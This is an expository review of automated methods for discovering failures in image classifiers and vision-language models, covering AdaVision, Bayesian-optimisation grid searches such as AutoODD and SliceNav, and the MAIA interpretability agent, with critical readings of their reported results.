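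### The comparison with AdaVision

Gao and colleagues write that AdaVision's bugs have failure rates "an order of magnitude higher" than those of Wiles and colleagues, at much lower computing cost. The remark comes from their discussion of related work, and they did not run the two methods against each other. (They also describe the pipeline as clustering errors from an evaluation set, when it actually clusters errors on pictures it has generated.)

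The arithmetic is roughly right for the first three failures. ResNet-50 failed on 56.93% of the images in AdaVision's topics and on an average of 3.7% of Imagen's pictures under the three descriptions, a ratio of about 15. But the two sets of images differ too much for this ratio to be of much use in comparing the methods. ResNet-50 failed on 15.7% of the web photographs that Gao and colleagues found with plain searches, and on about 0.5% of Imagen's plain pictures of cats, flies and crayfish. On ImageNet's test photographs of those animals, it failed on 16%, 8% and 18% respectively. Imagen's pictures are easy to classify because they show typical, clearly visible specimens.

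AdaVision's topics multiplied ResNet-50's failure rate by 3.6 over its baseline, and the three descriptions multiplied it by six to nine over theirs. The larger increase doesn't show that the pipeline is better, because AdaVision's baseline was already 15.7%, which is harder to multiply, and its users were looking for weaknesses in a different model, ViT-H/14, whose failure rate their topics multiplied by 21. The two teams also tested mostly different objects and counted mistakes differently. Wiles and colleagues accepted a wrong first guess if the second or third was right, whereas Gao and colleagues accepted any answer that named something in the picture, so "daisy" for a fly on a daisy is not a failure under their rule, but "chainlink fence" for a crayfish in a net is.

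The 36 later results weaken the claim further. Nine of them have failure rates above 10%, counting only one specific mistake in the model's first guess. However, the typical rate is about 2%, and some of the highest rates come from the doubtful results.

The low rates also partly reflect the pipeline's ability to detect rare failures. An AdaVision user who looked through 50 pictures of flies on flowers would probably see none mistaken for bees and would drop the topic. The pipeline can detect an error rate of 0.72%, and show that it is hundreds of times the baseline, because its pictures come with labels and it can generate millions of them. At that rate, a system that classified a million flies on flowers would mislabel about 7,200 of them as bees. But for someone deciding whether to trust a model in a given setting, it is usually more useful to know about conditions in which the model fails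 a quarter of the time, and AdaVision is better suited to finding those.

### Later automatic pipelines

Some recent tools still leave out the retest. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) cluster the test images of a military vehicle classifier and ask a VLM for a five-word description of a ten-image collage from each cluster. The descriptions overlapped, and the team concludes that the results don't yet justify full automation. *GH-ESD* does test its hypotheses, but only on existing images, by checking whether errors become more common as images fit the description better.

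*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) makes captions less of a bottleneck by changing how the program forms hypotheses. It starts with a list of attributes, including the object, background, lighting and resolution, and tags every image with a value for each. The program then searches for combinations of tags with high failure rates. It drops every group with fewer than ten images without examining its subdivisions, since they can't contain more images than the group does. It also removes combinations on which the model does better than on the broader group, so the description keeps only tags that make the failure worse. HiBug2 also predicts failures that its original images don't contain, partly by swapping one tag for another. The tested classifiers' performance dropped by up to 64.6% on the predicted groups.

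Better image generators have made it easier to retest with generated pictures, but generators also fail systematically. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FailureAtlas*, found more than 247,000 groups of prompts that the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets wrong, and linked these failures to a shortage of training examples. A tested model is also likely to be weak on rare scenes, so the generator may be least reliable on the hypotheses that most need testing. Having a VLM check each picture against its prompt can guard against this. *SafeFix* (2025) filters generated images this way before using them to repair a model, and the same filter would work before a retest.

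Another answer is to look for new photographs. *DASH* (2025) searches for real images in which a VLM reports an object that isn't there. One version searches with text queries from a language model. The failures it finds are easy to understand, such as mountainsides that make the VLM report a ptarmigan, a bird that lives there. The other version starts from the same text but optimises an image to search with. It finds pictures further from the original text, including beads that make a VLM report a leopard. In one comparison it found ten clusters, while the text queries found four. A program that relies on written guesses can miss a failure like the beads, because few people or language models would think of it.

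Wiles and colleagues' pipeline generates its hypotheses once, while *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites them for 300 rounds. A teacher model sent 18,148 questions about images to a small VLM and updated a written list of the VLM's weaknesses as the answers came in. It found 24 new clusters of failures, half of them by round 41 and the rest by round 51. Another 10,872 graded questions turned up no more, which could mean the loop had found everything or kept looking in the same places. The rewrites mostly added evidence rather than identifying causes. One hypothesis began as a weakness at reading prices, times and codes, and grew into a list that included licence plates, missing percent signs and "35%" read as "39".

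*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) comes closer to identifying causes. Its method varies known factors in synthetic images, corrects the weaknesses it finds, and repeats the audit on the updated model until no important factor remains. One experiment tested the recognition of simple shapes. The researchers could set each shape's size, rotation and position separately, and they had planted biases for the audit to find. Because they control each factor, they can tell whether position or rotation is responsible for a failure, which they couldn't tell from a caption of a whole scene. However, someone has to list the factors in advance, and the program can't discover any others.

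## Searching a grid of conditions with a statistical model

A grid search also starts from a list of factors, but it tests ordinary scenes instead of synthetic shapes. The factors are conditions such as weather, time of day and viewpoint, and the tester lists the values each can take. Every combination of values is a point in a grid, and a text-to-image generator or a collection of photographs supplies images for it. Each point already has a description, such as "a stop sign in fog, at night, from the side", so the tester doesn't need a captioning model to infer what the failures have in common.

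The grid can be too large to test in full. Five conditions with six values each give 7,776 combinations, or almost 390,000 images at 50 per combination. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) reduced the number with combinatorial testing, a software engineering technique that selects a small set of combinations in which every pair of values, or every triple, occurs at least once. Covering all the pairs in the five-condition grid takes at least 36 combinations. They used this method to find rare settings in which one classifier was more likely to call a minivan a snowplow, and another classifier was more likely to call it a police van.

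Combinatorial testing is an open loop, so even if the first ten tests in fog all fail, the plan stays the same. A statistical model can close the loop. After each test, it predicts the failure rate at every untested point, and the program uses these predictions to choose the next test.

### Predicting failure and uncertainty

The usual model for this is a Gaussian process. An early use was in mining, where, as Agnihotri and Batra (2020), in *Exploring Bayesian Optimization*, recount, Krige modelled concentrations of gold in the ground. In a grid search, the Gaussian process assumes that similar conditions have similar failure rates. A function called the kernel, *k*, sets how strongly the rates at two points go together, and it falls as the points become less alike. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, gives the prediction for an untested point *x* as

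μ(x) = μ₀ + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (f − μ₀)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

Here μ(x) is the predicted failure rate and σ(x) is the uncertainty, as a standard deviation. X is the set of tested points, f holds their measured failure rates, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of those points, and μ₀ is the failure rate the tester expects before testing. The K⁻¹ term stops two nearly identical tests from counting as two separate pieces of evidence.

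When only one earlier test is relevant, the formulas reduce to μ₀ + ρ(f₁ − μ₀) for the prediction and σ₀√(1 − ρ²) for the uncertainty. Here f₁ is the result of that test, ρ is its correlation with the new point, and σ₀ is the uncertainty before any test.

Suppose a tester expects a stop sign detector to fail on 20% of images, with an uncertainty of 20 percentage points. The detector then fails on 40% of images in heavy fog and on none in clear noon light. Light fog has a correlation of 0.8 with heavy fog, and an overcast noon has a correlation of 0.8 with a clear one. Snow at night is uncorrelated with either tested condition.

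An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose which point to test next. One common rule picks the point with the highest μ + λσ, where λ sets the weight given to uncertainty.

| Untested condition | Predicted failure rate | Uncertainty | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 36% | 12 | 48 | 72 |
| Overcast noon | 4% | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Snow at night | 20% | 20 | 40 | 80 |

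With λ at 1, the program tests light fog next because failure looks likely there. This is called exploitation. With λ at 3, it explores by testing snow at night, because the earlier tests give no information about that condition.

Bayesian optimisation is the loop of fitting the model, choosing a point, testing it and fitting again. Frazier recommends it when each test takes a lot of resources, only a few hundred tests are possible, and there are at most about 20 conditions. The most common acquisition rule is expected improvement, which estimates how far a new test is likely to exceed the highest failure rate so far.

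Standard Bayesian optimisation looks for a single highest point, but a tester usually wants to find every region where the model fails. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this depends on the acquisition rule, which chooses each new test. Each rule was given 90 tests on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. When the search sampled only where the statistical model predicted failure, 71% of tests failed, but the estimate of the overall failure probability was off by 22%. When it sampled only where the statistical model was most uncertain, 4% of tests failed and the estimate was off by 4.4%. Combining these two rules with a third, which tests along the predicted edges of failure regions, produced failures in 30% of tests and an estimate that was off by 3.6%.

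The team also tested a neural network that finds the runway in a simulated aircraft's camera images. They varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and 571 of 999 tests failed. A random sample of typical landings would have included only about six failures. But much of this gap probably comes from testing unusual approaches, which a random search could also do. On an artificial problem that the team designed to resemble the runway detector's failures, uniformly random tests failed 34% of the time and their method's tests failed 59% of the time.

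### Choosing prompts for a dog classifier

Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, applied this loop to a classifier that decides whether a picture contains a dog. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet's validation images. Their grid had 1,344 combinations of four kinds of weather, seven locations, two times of day, eight coat colours and three viewpoints. They removed impossible combinations, such as snow inside a house, which left 1,032.

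For each combination, a program put the five values into a fixed template to make a prompt, such as one for a brown dog seen from the side in a city on a sunny day. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 then produced images from that prompt. CLIP compared each image with all 1,032 prompts, and the program kept the image only if the prompt that produced it matched best. Some combinations took hundreds of attempts to yield 50 acceptable images.

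The team first tested the whole grid, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes per combination. They could then run each search method ten times against the stored results. Combinatorial testing was little better than random choice. For example, covering every triple of values required 61 combinations, and the classifier did well on most of them. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the worst combinations found so far, did much better, and Bayesian optimisation did better still.

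Bayesian optimisation found all 103 combinations in the worst tenth after about 300 tests according to one passage of the paper, and about 410 tests (40% of the grid) according to another. That takes 60 to 80 hours of computing, compared with 200 for the whole grid. A random search would need about 1,023 tests on average to find all 103, which is nearly the whole grid.

In a real search, though, testers don't know in advance which combinations are the worst, so they can't tell that test 300 is the time to stop. Le Coz and colleagues warn that a partial search can miss a combination that is difficult for a different reason than the others.

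Their choice of statistical model adds to that risk. They used a lasso, a form of linear regression, instead of a Gaussian process because it predicted best from few tests. A lasso doesn't estimate how uncertain its predictions are, so it can't direct the search towards unfamiliar conditions. In the form they used, it also adds up a separate effect for each value, so it can learn that blue dogs and night scenes are both difficult, but not that blue dogs are difficult only at night. This didn't matter much on their grid, since a random forest, which can learn such combinations, predicted about equally well.

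The generator may also cause some of the failures. It tended to put sunglasses on dogs at the beach, and it drew nearly every green dog in the mountains on a rainy night as a cartoon. Changing "raining" to "snowing" in the prompt removed the cartoons. A grid search could report the rainy combination as a weakness of the classifier when the cause is the cartoon style.

Later searches have changed both the predictor and the way they explore. *FATE-VLA* (2026) tests models that control robots from images and instructions. It uses a random forest to predict failure and scores each candidate as

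α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier tests

Distance takes the place of the Gaussian process's uncertainty, so the search can explore without one.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Gaussian process but trains it on results from other models, so the search starts with an estimate of which questions are hard. On one set of reasoning questions, the tested model failed 48% of the questions the method chose, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. The failures were slightly less varied, with a diversity score of 0.54 against 0.59. These were text questions, and the team used images only to estimate overall error rates.

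### An agent with a statistical override

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) combines a Gaussian process with a language model. A Gaussian process bases its predictions only on its kernel and the results so far, while a language model can suggest before any tests are run that an aircraft is hard to see in fog. "ODD" stands for operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work.

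The prober is a language-model agent that receives a list of categories and their possible values. At each step, it reasons about the results so far and picks one value from every category. The program makes a matching image, runs the tested model on it and reports whether the model failed. The program also fits a separate Gaussian process for each category, using text embeddings to measure how similar the values are. At each step, it has a fixed probability, ε, of discarding the agent's choice and testing a combination that the Gaussian processes select. Martin and colleagues tried ε at 0 and at 0.1, which overrides the agent in about one step in ten. The run ends when the agent decides to stop and writes a summary of the failures.

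The first experiment used the ten handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. The team trained small classifiers to recognise both digit and colour, and planted gaps by leaving ten combinations out of each training set. One classifier was trained without any 7s, another without cyan, and a third without ten random pairs of digit and colour.

The agent found the failures much faster when they formed a pattern. After seeing a cyan 3 and a cyan 8 fail, it could test the other cyan digits, but finding one randomly placed gap didn't help it locate the next. A random search would need about 92 tests on average to find all ten gaps, whether or not they formed a pattern. The agent was fastest with the missing colour, which Martin and colleagues attribute to the digits' embeddings being closer together than the colours'. So the speed of the search depends partly on how the text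 encoder represents the words in the list.

The second experiment tested AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft from a plane's camera. The grid had three times of day, four levels of cloud, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather. This makes 1,440 combinations, including some that hardly occur, such as a thunderstorm under a clear sky. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the scenes from templates based on real aviation footage, and the program added moving aircraft from recorded videos. In one test, AirTrack failed on a scene over an industrial area at twilight in summer, with overcast skies and heavy rain.

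On this larger grid, overriding the agent with the Gaussian processes' choice found failures faster than overriding it with a random choice, and found many more failures than leaving the agent alone. On the 100 digit combinations, the two kinds of override performed about equally well. Martin and colleagues conclude that the statistical model becomes more useful as the grid grows, because it keeps track of what the search has already covered.

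Another variant let the agent consult the Gaussian processes itself, through a tool that returned the uncertainty for any combination. This did considerably worse than either override, even though the agent consulted them more often than the fixed rule would have. The agent was inconsistent about which combinations it looked up, and it sometimes repeated a test whose result could not change.

*AutoODD* is a small demonstration. Martin and colleagues present the results as curves, without a table of failure counts, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. No one planted failures in AirTrack, so there is no complete list to check the search results against. Some failures may also come from the generated scenes.

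The paper is also inconsistent about what the override does. The method section describes it as exploitation, testing the combination most likely to fail. The results section describes it as testing the most uncertain combination and guaranteeing coverage of the grid. The first rule tends to return to known failures, while the second moves away from them. Even the second guarantees coverage only if the run is long enough, and the agent can stop at any time. At one override in ten steps, overrides alone would need about 14,400 steps to cover 1,440 combinations.

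### A fixed rule for the next test

Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *What to Test Next*, argue that an agent alone is unsuitable for choosing safety tests because it provides no rule that anyone can audit. They work with VLMs that answer questions about driving scenes. Their grid has seven scene conditions and five types of question, which makes 3,840 combinations, and most of them have never been tested. In their system, SliceNav, a language model interprets the developer's request, but a fixed formula ranks the untested combinations:

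score = (1 − E)² × (1 + r)

E estimates how common a combination is, based on how often each of its values appears in the existing tests. To compute the risk term, r, the program finds the five tested combinations most similar to the new one and multiplies each one's error rate by its similarity. The risk term is the highest of these products, capped at 0.8.

Suppose a foggy highway at night has an E of 0.02, and a tested scene with a similarity of 0.9 to it has an error rate of 50%. Then r is 0.45 and the score is 0.96 × 1.45, or 1.39. A more common scene with an E of 0.10 and an equally similar neighbour with an error rate of 10% scores 0.81 × 1.09, or 0.88. A reviewer can trace the foggy highway's higher ranking to a particular earlier result.

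To compare this with an agent alone, the team gave GPT-5.2 each of 15 requests ten times and measured the overlap between its lists, which is the share of all combinations in two lists that appear in both. The overlap averaged 0.027, compared with 0.957 for SliceNav. The agent's choices were therefore hard to reproduce, but this doesn't show that they were worse. The agent was also at a disadvantage, because it saw only a summary of the earlier results and was choosing from an extended grid of more than 91 million combinations, where two sensible lists could easily have little in common.

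The evidence that the formula finds more failures is weaker. Aich and colleagues compared it with an adapted version of SliceFinder, an older method that looks for groups with high error rates in data already tested. Their adaptation predicts the risk of an untested combination by adding up the separate effects of its conditions. With 500 or 1,000 recommendations, SliceFinder missed less of the available failure risk on all three tested models, although its lists were less varied. The team emphasises the results for 5,000 recommendations, where the formula missed 65% less risk on one model and 71% less on another. But the grid contains only 3,840 combinations, so a limit of 5,000 leaves room for every untested one. SliceFinder's diversity scores are identical at 1,000 and 5,000 recommendations, which suggests that its list stopped at about 1,000 and that the formula missed less risk because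 its list was longer.

The rarity term also seems to contribute little. On one model, with 500 recommendations, the full formula had a missed-risk score of 0.562, the neighbour term alone had 0.558, and rarity alone had 0.627 (lower is better). Because E is a product over eight conditions, it is close to zero for most combinations, so the first factor is nearly always close to 1.

A grid makes it possible to count the combinations of conditions that remain untested. SliceNav reported that 225 of the 240 foggy-highway combinations had no tests, and neither did 934 of the 960 involving construction zones. An agent that writes its own experiments, such as MAIA, isn't limited to a fixed list of conditions, but without one it can't count how many remain untested. SliceNav also retrieved images for the missing foggy-highway combinations, but they covered only two, both in daytime on dry roads away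 from intersections.

Coverage is also limited to the conditions that a person listed. When a developer asked which snow and ice scenarios were missing, SliceNav had to use snowy roads for both, because its list of road conditions had no entry for ice. A language model can add values such as "icy" or "dusk" from a longer vocabulary, but this expands the grid to more than 91 million combinations. On that grid, the formula's 5,000 recommendations for one model had a missed-risk score of 0.353, compared with 0.356 for a random selection.

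## MAIA: an agent that writes its own experiments

Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT released MAIA in 2024. Unlike a grid search, this agent does not need a preset list of conditions to test. It takes a plain-English question about a vision model, writes a short program to run an experiment, examines the resulting images and numbers, and writes another program to follow up on what it finds.

A user can ask MAIA about failures, such as when a classifier doesn't recognise labradors, but most of the research on MAIA concerns neurons, the small units inside a network. Each neuron produces a number for every image, called its activation, and MAIA tries to describe the images that make this number high. These descriptions can point to failures. For example, if a dog classifier relies on a neuron that responds to labradors only on snow, it may struggle with labradors on a beach. However, the strongest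 evidence for MAIA is on describing neurons, and there is only limited evidence that it can find failures.

### How a round works

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a 2023 VLM from OpenAI that newer models surpassed long ago. GPT-4V first receives the documentation for a small Python library, then a prompt that sets the task. One half of the library gives access to the model being tested. With it, a single line of code returns a neuron's activation for an image and a copy of the image with the responsible region highlighted. The other half contains tools for obtaining and describing images.

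In each round, the agent writes its current hypotheses and a Python function to test them. A Python interpreter runs the function and returns the results, and the agent revises its hypotheses. The prompt tells it to continue until it has proved or disproved all of them, and then to write a description of the neuron and a short label. No rule sets how many images a hypothesis needs, so the agent decides when it has enough evidence.

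Writing code lets the agent combine tools freely. One program can generate three standing dogs, edit them so that one sits, one runs and one eats, and compare the neuron's activations on all six images. The same tools also work on other parts of a network. To study a whole classifier, researchers replace the neuron's activation with the classifier's score for a class, such as "labrador". MAIA has to fit each experiment into one self-contained function. Li and colleagues removed this restriction in MAIA's successor, SAIA.

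### The tools

The agent often begins with exemplars, the real images that activate the neuron most strongly. The exemplar tool runs ImageNet's validation images through the tested model and returns the top 15, darkening everything outside the region that caused the response. Exemplars help the agent form hypotheses but don't test them well. If all 15 show men in suits, the neuron could be responding to the suit, the tie or the face.

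The second tool generates images with Stable Diffusion v1.5 from prompts that the agent writes, so the agent can change one element of the described scene at a time. An example in the documentation starts with a fox and a rabbit watching a film under a starry sky, then replaces the rabbit with a bear, and then the night with a sunrise. However, each prompt produces a new picture, so the pose, colours and composition can also change.

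Editing avoids much of this problem. The agent supplies a prompt and an editing instruction, and the tool generates an image from the prompt, edits it with InstructPix2Pix and returns both versions. The documentation tells the agent to phrase edits as replacements, such as exchanging a bow tie for a plain shirt, because the editor handles removals badly, but some edits still go wrong.

A hypothesis about neckties may lead an agent to identify neckties in an ambiguous picture. To guard against this, MAIA can pass its images to a second copy of GPT-4V that isn't given the hypotheses or the earlier experiments. One function describes the highlighted region of each image, and another summarises what a group of images has in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA uses this check when earlier hypotheses have failed or the images are complicated. Since the check is optional, an agent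 with high confidence in a wrong hypothesis may never run it.

The last tool is a log, where the agent saves the results it chooses. It can't use unsaved results in later rounds. The log also compares new activations with a threshold taken from the exemplars and, if they fall below it, adds an instruction to continue experimenting. For example, if a neuron's exemplars are all pugs, generated pictures of assorted dogs might activate it only moderately, and the instruction would discourage the agent from settling on "dogs".

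### From exemplars to a conclusion

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from the team's own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes an experiment on one neuron. The exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA proposed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties, all of which fit the pictures.

It then tested each hypothesis separately with generated and edited images. In one test, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's activation rose. The face had a chin and an expression before and after the edit, so neither can explain the increase unless the editor also altered them. That leaves neckwear as the best of the three explanations.

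The edit alone doesn't show how broad the description should be. The neuron might respond to any tie, to anything around a neck, or only to ties on people. In an example from Rott Shaham and colleagues, MAIA tests this kind of question by generating images of a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child. If both produce high activations, the description doesn't need to mention people.

MAIA could use the same tools to investigate why flowers made a classifier mistake flies for bees, which Wiles and colleagues' pipeline left unexplained. It would replace the flower and keep the fly the same, as long as the image editor followed the instruction.

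### MILAN, a method without experiments

MAIA's main baseline is MILAN, which some of the same researchers introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). MILAN also starts from a neuron's 15 strongest exemplars, but it describes them in a single pass and never tests the description on a new image.

To train it, the researchers showed people the exemplars of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks and asked what the highlighted regions had in common. Three people described each neuron, which gave 60,000 descriptions. MILAN uses them to estimate how likely a person is to write the description *d* for the exemplars *E*, and how likely people are to write *d* for any neuron at all. It then picks the description with the highest value of

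log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The second term, with λ set to 0.2, favours descriptions that people rarely use for other neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. "Animals" has a probability of 0.10 for this neuron's exemplars and 0.05 for neurons in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001. Using natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.38. MILAN therefore picks the more specific description, even though people are less likely to write it for these exemplars.

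MILAN's errors include mislabeling brass instruments as noodle dishes and missing the cupcakes in a neuron that responds to both cupcakes and dog faces. It also can't separate features that always appear together in the exemplars, such as chins and neckties.

### Testing descriptions on new images

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA and MILAN on 100 neurons in each of three networks: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image encoder from a version of CLIP. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons, using MAIA's tools and instructions. The researchers typically needed about seven rounds of experiments per neuron, but as many as 39 for some.

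A good description should predict how the neuron will respond to new images. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that should not. For "intricate masks", the first group included a Venetian mask and the second a red bus. The descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the experts gave a total of 42 prompts per neuron. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose, for each description, the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The team generated the images and measured the neuron's activations.

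Each cell in this table gives the average activation on the images that best fit the description, then the average on those that fit it worst. A larger gap means a better description.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 2.75 / −0.55 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

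Three of the DINO averages in the paper don't match its results for individual layers, so the table uses averages recalculated from those results. The paper gives 0.54 for MAIA's second number and 1.97 / −0.23 for the experts.

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks. The team describes MAIA as often on par with the experts, which is fair for CLIP, where MAIA had the larger gap. The experts did better on ResNet-152 and much better on the recalculated DINO figures. However, the expert averages come from only about 25 neurons per network, so a few neurons with very large activations can shift them.

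Nearly all of MAIA's advantage over MILAN on ResNet-152 comes from the last block of layers, where its best-fitting images averaged 7.10 and MILAN's 5.41. In the earlier layers, the two methods were within 0.05. Late layers tend to respond to objects and their parts, which are easy to name in a prompt, while early layers respond more to edges and textures.

The prompts come from the competing descriptions, so if all three miss what a neuron responds to, the test images will probably miss it too. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore treat the test mainly as a way to rank methods.

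A later test used real photographs and no language model. People read a description of a neuron and chose among four sets of four ImageNet images. One set strongly activated the neuron and the other three were random, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

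Ten people judged each of 25 neurons per network, so most of these percentages are uncertain by five or six points either way. MAIA's lead over MILAN is clear on ResNet-152 and DINO but less certain on CLIP. The experts came first on every network, and their lead on DINO is too large to be due to chance.

A rough description is often enough to pass this test. The description "hands" would separate photographs of hands lifting weights from random images even if the neuron responded only to the weights. Both tests also focus on a neuron's strongest responses. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scored descriptions against responses to all kinds of images, and several simpler methods matched or beat MAIA.

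### Synthetic neurons with known answers

Nobody knows for certain what a real neuron responds to, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic ones. Each consists of an object detector that searches an image for a chosen phrase and a second model that outlines what the detector finds. The detector's confidence serves as the activation. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. MAIA investigated them with the same tools it used on real neurons.

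Judges recruited online chose which of two descriptions better matched the true label. For the label "tail", they might choose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the human experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%.

The 53% is effectively a tie. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, or about 21, and ten judges made each comparison. With roughly 210 judgements, chance could move the result by about seven points in either direction. The 73% is more convincing because it is much further from 50% and MAIA described all 85 neurons.

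Synthetic neurons are probably easier to describe than many real ones, because each responds to something a detector can find from a short phrase. Some real neurons respond to edges, or to the radial pattern of flower petals and bicycle wheels. The team couldn't imitate these neurons with the detectors it had.

### How much the experiments add

Besides being able to experiment, MAIA uses GPT-4V, which is far more capable than MILAN's small captioning system and so might write better descriptions from the same 15 exemplars. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested this by removing some of MAIA's tools, using the neurons that the experts had described and the same scoring with generated images.

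| Network | Exemplars only | With Stable Diffusion v1.5 | With DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

Generating images widened the gap from 0.44 to 1.87 on CLIP, but only from 1.99 to 2.23 on ResNet-152, so GPT-4V did nearly as well there by looking at the exemplars. The paper doesn't make clear whether the agent also had exemplars in the last two columns, but the team reports that MAIA did best with both exemplars and generated images.

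Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better image generator, widened the gap by 39% on ResNet-152 and 30% on CLIP. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the quality of MAIA's tools may limit it more than its ability to use them. The gap shrank slightly on DINO, which doesn't support this conclusion.

Later work on language models suggests that letting an agent design its own experiments doesn't always help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of MAIA's creators, studied circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Claude Opus 4.1 used experimental tools to investigate each component, making an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds. In a comparison condition, the same model received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in one pass. Its explanations matched published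 human ones about equally well in both conditions.

That result may understate the value of experiments. Claude seemed to have memorized at least one of the published findings, and experiments add little when a model already has the answer. The published explanations are also sometimes wrong. One described a component as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word), but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples, it attended most to the previous token in only 42%. MAIA's tests on real neurons avoid this problem because they score predictions about images instead of agreement with an expert.

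Newer agents are closer to experts at some of this work. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), ten agent set-ups searched language models for features that respond to a given concept. The best set-up scored 92.91 for how selectively its chosen features responded, compared with 98.92 for an expert baseline. The agents were further behind at interventions, which test whether a feature affects what the model does.

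Researchers still use MAIA itself. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a compact version that runs on smaller VLMs and names visual concepts. Its instructions recommend only one to three prompts or edits per program, and after 25 rounds the agent is prompted to conclude.

### Removing a dog classifier's shortcuts

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested whether MAIA's judgements about neurons could improve a classifier. They used Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appears against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. The pairings are different in the test pictures, so a classifier that learned to recognise snow instead of a breed will make mistakes.

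The team trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, which classified 73.1% of the test images correctly. They used ℓ1 regularisation, a standard statistical method, to select the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in its final layer, then ran MAIA on each one. The agent had to label a neuron "selective" if it responded to one breed in every setting, and "spurious" if it responded to several breeds or depended on the background. When in doubt, it was to choose "spurious".

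MAIA often generated all four breeds in different settings. If a neuron's exemplars shared a background, it tested whether the background caused the response. It labelled 22 of the 50 neurons as selective. The team then fitted a simple classifier to those 22 neurons' activations, using pictures with the original, misleading backgrounds.

| Neurons used | Data for choosing and fitting | Test accuracy |
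|---|---|---|
| All 512 (original classifier) | Misleading backgrounds | 73.1% |
| 50 chosen by ℓ1 | Misleading backgrounds | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random | Misleading backgrounds | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by ℓ1 | Misleading backgrounds | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Misleading backgrounds | 83.7% |
| 147 chosen by ℓ1 | Balanced backgrounds | 83.0% |
| 22 chosen by ℓ1 | Balanced backgrounds | 86.5% |

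MAIA's selection raised accuracy by 10.6 points and removed about two fifths of the original errors. Using fewer neurons doesn't explain the gain, since the ℓ1 method also selected 22 and reached only 75.7%. Somewhat less than half of the gain came from first narrowing the 512 neurons to 50, which didn't involve MAIA.

In the last row, the ℓ1 method chose 22 neurons using 320 pictures in which breeds and backgrounds were balanced. Those neurons reached 86.5%, 2.8 points more than MAIA's selection. Someone who can collect a few hundred balanced pictures doesn't need the agent for this task. MAIA is more useful when nobody has such pictures, or nobody knows which features to balance.

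But the researchers had already supplied the general failure hypothesis for this experiment, so MAIA only had to check which neurons it applied to. The prompt listed the five settings in the training pictures and defined a neuron that depended on context as spurious, though it never named the pairings of breed and background.

The conditions were also favourable to MAIA. The Spawrious images were made with Stable Diffusion v1.4, and MAIA generated its test images with v1.5, so the two sets probably looked much alike. A classifier trained on photographs might respond less predictably to generated dogs. The 83.7% also comes from one selection of neurons in one classifier.

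### Searching for a classifier's biases

In the other experiment on a whole model, MAIA had to find the weakness itself. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave it access to ResNet-152's score for a class, such as "labrador retriever". They asked it to find situations in which the score was low even though the object was present, or in which only part of the class scored high. The prompt suggested looking for differences by gender, ethnicity, breed and context. MAIA then generated its own pictures to look for them.

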